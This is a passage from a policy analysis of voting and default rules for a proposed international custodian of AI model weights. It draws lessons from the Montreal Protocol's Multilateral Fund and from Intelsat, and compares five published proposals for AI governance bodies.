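The separate majorities add little to the two-thirds threshold. Of the 1,471 ways for ten or more of the 14 members to vote in favour, they rule out only 70. In all 70, one side is united and exactly three members of the other side join it. Recipients have reason to worry about these cases, since a rich donor can offer favours to individual members. But the separate majorities only raise the number of recipients that united donors must win over from three to four.

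The Committee went at least twenty years without using the voting rule. *The Multilateral Fund* (Reed 2011), a July 2011 presentation by a member of the Fund's staff to the designers of the Green Climate Fund, reported that the Committee had always decided by consensus. By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid out $3.9 billion of the $5.1 billion that donors had pledged since 1991, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

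Although the two blocs are equal, some countries within each have taken part more regularly than others. The terms of reference mention no permanent seat for the United States, though Talbot writes that the size of its contribution earned it one. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, describes an informal arrangement in which the United States and Japan attended every meeting, as did China, India or both, while other countries took turns. The United States, Japan and China all had seats in 2025. On a custodian's board, a small beneficiary state might likewise hold a seat for one year in ten, while a large one with its own AI ambitions held one continuously.

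A custodian could copy two of the Committee's procedures. Reed notes that countries may not speak for their own projects at its meetings, so the agencies that would carry out the projects present them. Under the terms of reference, the Committee itself assesses projects that cost more than $500,000, and a developing country that disagrees with a decision on a smaller project can ask the Committee to review it. Similarly, a custodian's staff could handle routine requests for access to a model, with an appeal to the board.

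### Twenty years without loans

A long disagreement over loans suggests how much the recipients' veto matters. The Fund could in principle lend money on easy terms instead of making grants. Kelly reports that donors and recipients disagreed over this, that a debate in April 2003 hardened their positions, and that they never reached consensus. Presumably the donors wanted the loans. In 2011 grants still made up 99% of the funding.

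The Committee has since changed its position slightly. In July 2026 it approved two schemes, worth $44 million in total, that will use repayments from energy-efficiency projects in Thailand, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan to finance further projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The schemes supplement the grants that help countries comply with the treaty.

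Recipients could protect the existing terms because those terms applied by default. Donors have the stronger veto over new projects, even though both sides have the same number of votes, because a project gets no money until the Committee approves it.

### London, June 1990

By 1989 China had 12 factories making CFCs and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). Both countries still used little, but together they had 35% of the world's population, and their demand was growing fast. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the world's 1986 output of CFCs even if all four complied.

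China wanted the industrial countries to finance the fund entirely and to supply substitutes "free of charge". India cared more about technology. It feared depending on chemicals it could not make itself, so it wanted the treaty to compel Western companies to share their methods. The chief American negotiator later recalled that industrial countries regarded this demand as "environmental blackmail". According to The Hindu, it failed after China softened its position.

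The United States at first wanted to work through the World Bank with existing money. It changed its position on 15 June 1990, less than two weeks before the parties met in London, partly because European governments had already agreed to support a fund. Countries still disagreed about who should control it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that several developing countries wanted the parties to run the fund directly through an executive committee. A "major potential contributor", unnamed in the report, would accept no new bureaucracy and wanted the World Bank to finance the investments.

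Each side got part of what it wanted. The parties created the committee and split its seats equally between donors and recipients, while the World Bank and UN agencies carry out the projects. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if India and China joined. They refused to give up patent rights, but developing countries gained a right of appeal if they did not receive effective technology. The Americans also obtained a clause stating that the fund set no precedent. Later funds nevertheless copied the equal votes, which the article *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

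India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, thought the money was inadequate because India's share was $40 million and switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals might cost the country $600 million. She and the Chinese delegate still left London saying they would recommend joining the protocol, and both countries later joined.

The voting rule probably did not persuade them. Pfluger explains their decisions by the money, the technology and the threat of trade sanctions, and describes India as reluctant to the end. Giving donors and recipients equal seats on the committee probably made the promise of money more believable, but nobody can tell how much that mattered. The equal split may simply reflect how badly the donors needed two countries that could undo the treaty by staying out.

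Smaller countries benefited from that bargaining power. Ghana and Jordan sat on the first Committee, while India and China did not, because they had not yet joined the Protocol. Most beneficiaries of AI could also do little to threaten a producer. They would do better to negotiate alongside the few states that might build advanced models, or host the computers for someone else to build them, and to settle the voting rule before those states accept separate offers.

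Equal votes did not solve India's problem of getting access to technology. In the 1990s, foreign companies would share their substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals with one leading Indian business group only in return for majority stakes in Indian firms, according to the India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*. The Committee could pay for a licence but could not make a company sell one. Companies own the leading AI models too, so a charter signed by governments would be of little use unless each producer country also passed a law requiring its companies to deposit their weights.

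### Four other ways to balance two sides

Other institutions have balanced rich and poor members with different arithmetic:

- The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects, counts both states and money. If consensus fails, a motion needs the support of 60% of the participating states and of states that provide 60% of the contributions, much like the double majority that reformers have proposed for the IMF.
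- The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives ten votes to a donor group and ten to an implementer group, and a motion needs two-thirds of each. Companies, foundations and charities vote alongside governments.
- The Green Climate Fund divides 24 board seats equally between developed and developing countries. It looks for consensus, and since 2019 a four-fifths majority can decide if that fails.
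- MIGA, the World Bank agency that insures foreign investors against political risks, gives members votes for their shares. It then adds the same number of "parity votes" for every member, so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.

MIGA's method works because the poorer side has more members. If the richer side has R votes from shares and m members, and the poorer side has P votes and n members, the number of extra votes for each member is

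(R − P) / (n − m)

Suppose the four producers in the imaginary custodian have 60 votes and the 36 beneficiaries have 40. Each member then gets 20/32, or 0.625, extra votes, which brings both sides to 62.5.

If motions pass by a simple majority, equal totals protect the beneficiaries less than they seem to, because the four producers need only one of the 36 beneficiaries to win. Under the Multilateral Fund's rule, united donors need four of the seven recipients on the Committee. Under the Global Fund's rule, they would need seven of the ten implementers. Of the three rules, the Global Fund's is the safest for a side that fears the other will win over a few of its members with offers.

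The Global Environment Facility's rule would work badly for a custodian. A contributor with more than 40% of the total can block any motion alone, so if the United States and China each supplied half the models, each would have a veto. Members would also have to agree on what each model was worth to measure contributions.

The Multilateral Fund requires a majority of each side to approve a motion, so with only two producers, its rule would also give each a veto. In the Seabed Authority's chambers, a majority must object to block a motion, so one of two producers could not block it alone. To keep any single state from controlling the producers' side, a charter could add states to that side that supply chips, electricity or money, but the producers might then no longer trust it to protect their models.

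### The next contribution

The Executive Committee decides how to spend the Fund's money, but all parties negotiate the amount it receives every three years, and a donor can refuse to pay more. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties agreed on $695 million in November 2026, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier periods. The Multilateral Fund lists the 2024–2026 budget as $965 million.

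The Ozone Secretariat calls the new sum adequate. Many delegates disagreed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), but the recipients could not use their half of the Committee's seats to raise it.

Donors have mostly paid what they pledged. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their payments in 1992, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*, but by 2011 donors had paid more than 97% of all pledges. The fund's weak point is that donors may pledge too little in the next round, or nothing at all.

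The United States, a donor to the Green Climate Fund, withdrew from it and gave up its board seat with immediate effect on 8 January 2026 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund*, 2026). A presidential memorandum the day before had also ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, and only parties to that convention may be represented on the board (Green Climate Fund, 2026). Developing countries held half the board's seats, but the board had no vote on the withdrawal. It could still decide how to use the money the fund already held.

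A producer that left a custodian would do more damage than a donor that left the Fund. Other donors can replace lost contributions, but perhaps only one other state could supply a model of the same quality, and it might have the same reasons to refuse. Unspent money from earlier years also keeps most of its value, unlike old weights, so the Montreal Protocol's parties could count $335 million of it towards their next budget.

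A producer could remain a member and still deposit its models six months late, or hand over a weaker version and keep the best one for its own companies and agencies. The gap between $360 million and a billion is easy to see, but showing that a deposited model is worse than one nobody outside has used takes careful testing. Meanwhile, the producer would keep its seat and its veto, unless the charter made them depend on deposits.

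The beneficiaries would need something to withhold in return, since more votes would not solve any of these problems. The Multilateral Fund's payments suggest how this might work. Under its longer agreements, the Fund pays in yearly instalments, each of which depends on verified cuts in the use of the chemicals. Reed counted 586 instalments by 2011, with penalties in only five cases. Beneficiaries of AI could reverse the arrangement by accepting the common rules in stages, each taking effect once the custodian had received and tested the models due by then. If deposits stopped, the latest restrictions would lapse.

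That would put pressure on a producer only if the producer valued those states' restraint. In 1990, donors offered 50% more money to bring in India and China. They would hardly have done so for a country with no CFC factories and little prospect of building one.

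## Intelsat and the voting rules proposed for international AI bodies

The United States helped to found Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, in 1964. It could have built the system alone, according to Forethought, whereas the donors to the ozone fund needed India and China to join them. The United States gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international body. Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their investment, and later tied the investment to how much each member used the satellites. Several proposals for international AI bodies discuss Intelsat, and one borrows much of its structure.

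### The largest vote plus 12.5

The American partner in Intelsat was the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company formed in 1963. According to COMSAT (1978), Congress directed it to establish a global system in cooperation with organisations in other countries. Comsat cast the American vote and, under a committee of the investors, managed the satellites for all the partners.

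The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each investor a quota, equal to its percentage of the costs, and one vote for each percentage point. An investor needed a quota of at least 1.5% for a committee seat, though smaller investors could combine their quotas to share one. The US quota started at about 61%. If the committee could not agree unanimously, ordinary motions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone.

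Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including budgets, charges, launches, large contracts and the quotas of new members. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. The United States held 61 of the 100 votes, so these decisions needed at least 73.5. If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for the choice of satellites for global coverage and for the budgets, contracts and launches of the early phases.

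| | First 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| Votes the United States needed from others | 12.5 of 39 | 8.5 of 39 |
| Votes others needed to block the United States | More than 26.5 of 39 | More than 30.5 of 39 |

The United States needed some European support under a margin of 12.5 but not under one of 8.5. According to Forethought, the drop was meant to stop the Europeans from blocking decisions indefinitely.

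The rule never mentions the United States, whose veto followed from its size. If the largest member has L votes, the others have 100 − L, and they can win without it only if

100 − L ≥ L + 12.5

This requires L to be 43.75 or less. The American share could not fall that far, because the treaty limited the combined original quotas of all later members to 17%. Everyone's quota shrank to make room for newcomers, but the United States would always keep at least 50.5%, according to Forethought. Countries that joined late could therefore never outvote it, but if they filled their 17%, they could supply all 12.5 extra votes it needed without any help from Europe.

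The list of fourteen decisions included setting general standards for ground stations but not approving a particular station. No station could use the satellites without the committee's approval, so in a dispute the United States could have approved or refused a country's station by itself. Approving a station is the closest thing in Intelsat to releasing model weights to a state, so a beneficiary state that wins a high threshold for "major decisions" should check whether the decision on its own application counts as one.

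Members were better protected against suspension. A member lost its rights if it was three months late with a payment, but the treaty gave no political grounds for suspending anyone.

### From 61% to a ceiling of 40%

The other members had several reasons to accept these terms. Few could have built satellites soon, and investing brought them more than a vote. When bids were equally good, the committee was supposed to spread contracts among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. Members could also use inventions from the jointly financed work without paying royalties, though only for Intelsat's own satellites. This right was more than India obtained under the Montreal Protocol, but it would not have helped a European firm build a competing system.

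The terms were also explicitly temporary. The treaty required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and promised that these would give every party a chance to contribute to general policy. Members were to aim at bringing them into force by January 1970, but missed that date by three years. The delay favoured the United States because the interim rules stayed in force.

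The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. Its text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), bases each member's investment share on its share of total satellite use, with a minimum for members that made little or no use of the satellites. Forethought reports that the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. A substantive motion on the new board needed two-thirds of the votes, which the United States could still prevent if it held the full 40%. But a motion could also pass if all but three governors supported it, so the United States could block one only if at least three other governors also withheld support.

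A new assembly gave each state one vote. According to Forethought, treaty changes needed approval from two-thirds of the states, together holding two-thirds of the investment, or from 85% of the states regardless of investment.

The United States could have blocked the new agreement, which needed the approval of states holding two-thirds of the old quotas, because it held more than a third. But it had promised in 1964 that there would be a revision, which presumably made refusal awkward. It also needed partners, because a telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end. A country that produces AI depends less on partners, since its models work just as well if no other country has access to them. This is the main reason to doubt that AI producers would reduce their own votes after nine years, as the United States did.

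The 1973 agreement also protected users regardless of their votes. Intelsat's main aim was to offer its services "on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world", and all users paid the same rate for the same type of use. A small country with a tiny share could rely on that clause, much as a depositor relies on its contract with the Bank for International Settlements. The proposals for AI have mostly borrowed Intelsat's voting formula, though this protection probably matters more to a beneficiary.

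### Five proposals for AI

Five published texts show how differently people would distribute control over advanced AI. None of them describes a custodian of weights exactly, and their purposes vary:

- Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.
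- The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to companies but open their shares to investors and governments worldwide.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the most dangerous development altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction.
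- *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same aim but sets up an agency modelled partly on the IAEA.
- Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, published by Uppsala University in August 2026, want mid-sized economies to build their own advanced models together.

| Proposal | Who votes | Threshold | What states without a vote get |
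|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Member states, by equity, with 52% for the United States | A majority, or two-thirds for major decisions | Limited access to models and a share of profits, if they follow the rules |
| Bostrom | Shareholders, with different votes for different classes of share | None specified | Whatever the companies sell and the host government allows |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Both must agree | Parties may use permitted AI under supervision; outsiders may not run the supervised kinds |
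| Treaty draft on the book's website | A council of 15, and all parties in a yearly conference | Mostly a majority | All parties vote; outsiders face the same ban |
| Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey | Members of the partnership | None specified | Nothing specified |

### Votes for investors

Forethought's project resembles the Intelsat of 1964 more than the Intelsat of 1973. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the production of AI chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. States and companies that joined later could buy up to 23%, but the companies' shares would carry no votes. The last 10% would go to countries in good standing, mainly those that don't train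 very large models without permission.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including the release of a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them. The proposal's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, which would give US allies some protection because any four founders could stop a release. However, the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement.

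That omission could matter a great deal, depending on how the project counts shares without votes. Companies might buy the whole 23%, and the 10% for countries in good standing might also carry no votes. In that case, if the two-thirds is a share of all equity, the founders' 67% is just enough, and almost any one of them could block a major decision. If it is a share of voting equity, the United States has 52 of 67, or 78%, and could make every major decision by itself. A one-line definition in the treaty would settle which share is meant.

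States in good standing that did not join would get profits, restricted access to models through the internet, trade in AI products, and promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would not get influence, which the note lists as a benefit of membership. Half of their 10% of the equity would be divided equally among countries and half by population. With 180 such countries, the equal half would give each about 0.03% of the equity. The members would also decide, as a major decision, whether a state was in good standing, so a non-member could lose all of these benefits without having a vote.

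The note concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible form of international control, because it assumes the United States would not accept less influence. Forethought is also less sure than before that such a project is desirable at all. One published objection is that countries outside the founding group have no reason to agree to a body in which the United States alone, or the founders together, can decide everything. Forethought's answer is essentially that the likely alternative is American control without partners. This may be true, but it gives a beneficiary a reason to accept the profits but little reason to give up its own AI programme.

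Two other features would be more useful to beneficiaries than the votes. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part of the key, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch to shut the data centres down. The World Health Assembly never had this kind of control over the smallpox stocks. With a divided key, a state that lost a vote could not simply take the weights. A custodian could give some parts of the key to beneficiary states, although Forethought's proposal gives them only to founders.

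The project's terms would also be temporary, like Intelsat's. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States still needed foreign ground stations in 1973, but whoever controlled AGI might need hardly anything from anyone else. A beneficiary should therefore bargain for its permanent rights before AGI is built.

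Bostrom's model has no governing body for states. Governments would buy shares in AI companies, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country, and vote as other shareholders do. Bostrom gives an illustrative example with three classes of share, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, and some of the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders.

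The case for this model is that it partly exists already, property rights are old and well tested, and rival powers that own part of a company have less reason to attack it. Bostrom also argues that it would be less unequal than an American state project, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from zero (perfect equality) to one (a single person has everything). Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, whereas a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Both figures are very high, and the comparison is of little use in judging a body in which every state has a vote.

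Bostrom concedes that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Critics have also objected that the model would give enormous wealth to the founders and early investors of AI companies. Bostrom has replied that governments could still tax that wealth.

The more serious weakness for a state that wants reliable access is that the host government could still block a company from selling its models. The order of June 2026 would have been just as effective if foreign governments had owned a fifth of Anthropic, because their shares would have entitled them to profits but not to use of the model. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort. This would help the states that hosted the data centres, but perhaps no others.

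### Two powers or fifteen

Scher and colleagues propose an executive council with the United States and China as members, which could act only if both agree. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system from day to day. The council could invite other states to its discussions as non-voting participants. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" these two countries, although the agreement allows for more.

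The practical reasons are that no such agreement could work without both powers, and that fewer members can change the rules more quickly when the technology changes. The council's members would also pay the regular budget, and a state that pays nothing would have no votes. The IMF also ties votes to money, but even its smallest members have some votes.

Other parties would have little say even over their own AI. A training run of more than 10²² arithmetic operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal with few exceptions. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but the draft gives no procedure for claiming either. A state that stayed out would fare worse, since only parties may own or operate the chips and supervised systems covered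 by the agreement.

If a custodian used this rule, each power could block releases to the other's friends. It could also protect its own friends from suspension, which would also need both votes. A state close to the United States or China might find this reassuring once it had access. A state with no patron would have to convince both powers to let it in, and could not stop them if they later agreed to suspend it.

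The treaty draft on the book's website shares much of this text but distributes power very differently. Every party would have one vote in a conference that sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten members of a 15-seat council. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). These five would have no veto, and most council decisions would need a simple majority, so eight elected members could outvote them. Appointing or removing the head of the agency would take a two-thirds majority, which the ten elected members could reach on their own. Those ten would also form a quorum, so the five could not stop the council from acting by staying away.

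The annotations cite the IAEA as the model, but Article VI of the IAEA's Statute reserves seats for the most advanced states, while the draft reserves them for five powers named in a 1945 agreement. This avoids arguments about which states are most advanced. It also gives Russia a permanent seat in a body for AI but gives none to South Korea or the Netherlands, without which the chip industry could hardly function.

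Of the five proposals, this one gives ordinary states by far the most power, but only over restrictions. The council would approve inspections and oversee limits on training, but the voting rules would not oblige anyone to share a model. A producer might accept equal votes on a ban it wants its rival to obey, yet refuse them on the release of its own weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) likewise gives an IAEA for AI the task of harmonising and monitoring national rules. Comparisons with the IAEA usually focus on its inspections and pay less attention to its other task, spreading nuclear technology.

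Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The same must be true of the other draft, because the two leading producers would have to accept that thirteen other governments could outvote them.

### Votes for those who build

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey start from the June 2026 cut-off, when the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO were among the organisations that lost access to Claude Mythos 5. They argue that unless a country like Sweden builds models with partners, it can either depend on foreign models or avoid them and fall behind. The partners would pool computing power, electricity, researchers and data, and share costs, access and key decisions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for what it calls bridge powers, which could act as trusted suppliers to industries that need reliable AI.

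The Uppsala proposal does not specify how members would vote, which decisions count as key, or whether a large contributor would have more say. Under the proposal, a small group would start the partnership and common institutions would mature later. That may be sensible for governments that trust each other, but it would leave the hardest question, how to divide voting power, until some members had already contributed more than others. In the early IMF, the same countries lent and borrowed. A partnership of this kind would have some of the same advantage, because its members would both produce and use its models.

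Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge two practical problems. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States, and pooling it would not produce more chips. Newer methods let data centres in different countries train one model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of them at the scale of the largest models.

A poor state with little electricity and few researchers would have little to offer as a member, and the proposal contains no commitments to outsiders. Such a state might still benefit indirectly if the partnership succeeded, because a custodian would then have a third source of strong models. Washington and Beijing would be less sure that withholding a deposit would leave the custodian with nothing worth releasing. The partnership might also be more willing to deposit, since its members would know what losing access is like,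 although by then they would be producers with their own models to protect.

### What governments have set up

Governments have so far used equal voting to appoint an advisory body that controls no AI. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them, with one vote per state. No more than two experts may share a nationality or an employer, which prevents the leading AI producers from filling the panel with their own scientists.

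In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A large majority can therefore staff an international AI body over American objections, but this panel's task is to assess evidence and publish reports, which requires nothing that the United States could withhold.

A beneficiary might still find the method of appointment useful. A custodian needs specialists to judge whether a state can keep weights secure or whether a deposited model is as good as its producer says. If the custodian's head chose the candidates and all members voted on the list, the producers could not appoint these specialists alone. The producers would probably accept this method more readily for a panel of advisers than for the board.

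China has proposed a body with wider ambitions, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and presented it partly as a way to help developing countries share in AI. The announcement included no charter or voting rules. The voting rules, especially for decisions that China opposes, would matter more to a state deciding whether to join than the promise of help.

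Some states may eventually have to choose between rival institutions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe the United States and China as moving further apart. Competition could bring beneficiaries better offers, as it did for India and China when the ozone treaty needed their participation. It could also leave each institution with a single producer, and no voting rule could then make up for losing that producer's next model.

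## One release decision under five voting designs

None of the five published proposals for AI bodies works out how a vote on one state's access would go, but an invented case can show it. In this case, a custodian has 38 members: two producers, eight of their allies and 28 beneficiaries. One beneficiary, the applicant, asks to run an advanced model on the custodian's computers for its hospitals and ministries, and the members vote on the release. Some years later, a neighbour accuses the applicant of using the model to break into the neighbour's networks, and the members vote on a suspension.

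Both motions can run under five designs, each with a model in an existing institution:

- Equal votes: every member has one vote, as in the World Health Assembly.
- Weighted votes: each producer has 20 votes, each ally has 4 and each beneficiary has 1, which makes 100 in all. The IMF works in a similar way.
- Designated seats: a board of 15 has six seats for the two producers and four of their allies, and the beneficiaries elect nine of their own number to the rest. The IAEA's Board mixes seats in this way.
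- Two chambers: a motion needs six of the ten producers and allies, and also 15 of the 28 beneficiaries. The Multilateral Fund requires separate majorities of this kind.
- Agreed criteria: the staff give access to any state that meets published conditions, as with the nuclear fuel bank, unless majorities in both chambers vote to stop it.

The table assumes that everyone votes, that the producers and allies oppose the release and later want the suspension, and that the beneficiaries want the opposite. Each entry shows the smallest group from that side that can succeed. If a side cannot succeed alone, the entry shows the fewest members it must win over from the other side and how many of its own it then needs.

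| Design | Beneficiaries can release with | Producers and allies can stop a release with | Producers and allies can suspend with | Beneficiaries can stop a suspension with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, majority (20 of 38) | 20 beneficiaries | All 10, plus 9 beneficiaries | All 10, plus 10 beneficiaries | 19 beneficiaries |
| Equal votes, two-thirds (26 of 38) | 26 beneficiaries | All 10, plus 3 beneficiaries | All 10, plus 16 beneficiaries | 13 beneficiaries |
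| Weighted votes, majority (51 of 100) | 27 beneficiaries, plus 1 producer and 1 ally | 2 producers and 3 allies | 2 producers and 3 allies | 26 beneficiaries, plus 1 producer and 1 ally |
| Weighted votes, 85 of 100 | 25 beneficiaries, plus 2 producers and 5 allies | 1 producer | All 10, plus 13 beneficiaries | 16 beneficiaries |
| Designated seats, two-thirds (10 of 15) | All 9 elected members, plus 1 designated | All 6 designated members | All 6 designated, plus 4 elected members | 6 elected members |
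| Two chambers | 15 beneficiaries, plus 6 producers or allies | 5 producers or allies | 6 producers or allies, plus 15 beneficiaries | 14 beneficiaries |
| Agreed criteria | No vote | 6 producers or allies, plus 15 beneficiaries | 6 producers or allies, plus 15 beneficiaries | 14 beneficiaries |

If votes are equal and the threshold rises from a majority to two-thirds, the producers and allies can stop a release by winning over three beneficiaries instead of nine, but they need 16 instead of ten to get a suspension.

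Weighted voting with a simple majority gives the beneficiaries very little power. The two producers and any three allies together have 52 votes, so they can refuse the release or order the suspension even if all 28 beneficiaries object. With an 85% threshold, any 16 beneficiaries can block a suspension and keep the access they already have, but a single producer can block any release.

A producer that wants a suspension has fewer governments to persuade on the board with designated seats. It needs the votes of four elected members, compared with 16 beneficiaries when all 38 members vote. At any time, 19 of the 28 beneficiaries have no seat, and the applicant could easily be one of them. But if a release needs a two-thirds vote, the six designated members must stay united to block it. If one ally joins the nine elected members, they can pass it.

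With two chambers, a release can have 33 supporters, including every beneficiary, and still fail because the producers and their allies split five to five. A suspension can have 24 supporters and fail because 14 beneficiaries vote against it.

### The same opinions under two defaults

All these results on release, except those under agreed criteria, assume that the applicant gets no access unless a motion passes. Suppose the two-chamber custodian has to decide, and four allies and 20 beneficiaries want the applicant to have access, while both producers, the other four allies and eight beneficiaries are against it. Members then favor access by 24 to 14.

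If access needs approval, the motion to release gets four of ten votes in the producers' chamber and fails, so the applicant does not get the model. If the charter grants access unless the members refuse it, they vote on a motion to refuse. That motion gets six of ten votes in the producers' chamber but only eight of 28 in the other chamber, so it also fails and the applicant gets the model. The members' opinions, the chambers and the thresholds are the same in both cases.

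If access requires a vote of approval, 33 supporters may be too few. But if access is granted unless members vote to refuse it, five supporters are enough when they all sit in the producers' chamber, because the other five members there fall short of the majority needed to refuse.

Coleman's measure of a body's power to act allows a comparison with the other designs. It is the share of all possible combinations of votes that pass a motion. If this share is *p*, the applicant gets access in *p* of the combinations when a motion must pass to grant it, and in 1 − *p* when access is granted unless a motion to refuse it passes.

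| Voting rule | Access needs approval | Refusal needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, majority | 48% | 52% |
| Equal votes, majority | 44% | 56% |
| Two chambers | 16% | 84% |
| Designated seats, two-thirds | 15% | 85% |
| Equal votes, two-thirds | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Weighted votes, 85% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A beneficiary unhappy with the two chambers could campaign for equal votes and a simple majority. Winning that large concession would raise the figure from 16% to 44%. Keeping the chambers but reversing the default would instead raise it to 84%. The default matters most under the strictest voting rules and hardly at all under a simple majority.

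These percentages assume that governments vote as if by tossing a coin, and real blocs would produce different figures. The assumption makes the weighted majority look the fairest in the table, although two united producers and three allies can control it. But the effect of the default doesn't depend on this assumption, because whenever a motion is hard to pass, the side that has to pass it is at a disadvantage.

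Suppose that in an emergency the custodian's head cuts off the applicant at once, and the members have to vote within two weeks. If the cut-off lapses unless both chambers confirm it, 14 beneficiaries can restore access. If it lasts until both chambers lift it, five producers or allies can keep the applicant out indefinitely. A clause requiring the members to "review" the decision wouldn't settle which rule applies, and each side could sign it believing it had secured the rule it wanted.

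### Two camps of five

The producers might not vote together. Suppose they are rivals with four allies each, and one of them, the patron, is a friend of the applicant. The patron's camp wants the release, the rival's camp opposes it, and the 28 beneficiaries belong to neither camp. On the board of 15, each camp has three of the designated seats.

| Design | The patron's camp can release with | The rival's camp can stop the release with |
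|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, two-thirds | 21 beneficiaries | 8 beneficiaries |
| Weighted votes, majority | 15 beneficiaries | 14 beneficiaries |
| Weighted votes, 85 of 100 | Not possible without the rival | No help |
| Designated seats, two-thirds | 7 elected members | 3 elected members |
| Two chambers | 15 beneficiaries and 1 defector from the rival's camp | No help |
| Agreed criteria | No vote | 15 beneficiaries and 1 defector from the patron's camp |

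The biggest change is under weighted votes with a simple majority. When the producers were united, the 28 beneficiaries could not stop them. Now the producers are split, with 36 votes in each camp, and whichever camp wins over 15 of the beneficiaries carries the motion. The beneficiaries' combined 28% of the votes has become decisive without any change in the charter. They would be unwise to rely on this for long, because the two producers could quickly settle their differences and outvote everyone else.

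Under the 85% rule and in the two-chamber custodian, each camp can reject applications from the other's allies and protect its own allies from suspension, however badly they behave. A beneficiary without a patron is worse off, since either camp can reject its application and neither has much reason to defend it later. When the producers' chamber splits five to five, the result depends on the exact wording of the voting rule. If a motion failed only when six of the ten members opposed it, as in the Seabed Authority's chambers, neither camp could block it alone.

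Agreed criteria reverse this outcome. Every qualifying state with a patron gets access, because five votes in the producers' chamber are enough to protect that access. A producer might refuse to deposit any models, because this rule would let states friendly to its rival use them.

The camps would also differ more in bargaining power than in votes. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. A custodian that lost its American deposits would fall back by about seven months. If it lost the Chinese ones, it would keep its best model but have less variety and less protection against American pressure. An American threat to leave would therefore carry more weight than a Chinese one under every design in the table.

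### Members with a stake in the result

The applicant could vote on its own suspension, and so could the neighbour that accused it. The UN Charter has a rule for such cases. Under Article 27(3), "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The rule also applies to the permanent members of the Security Council, so it formally removes their veto when they are parties to the dispute. It does not cover decisions under Chapter VII, which deals with sanctions and the use of force.

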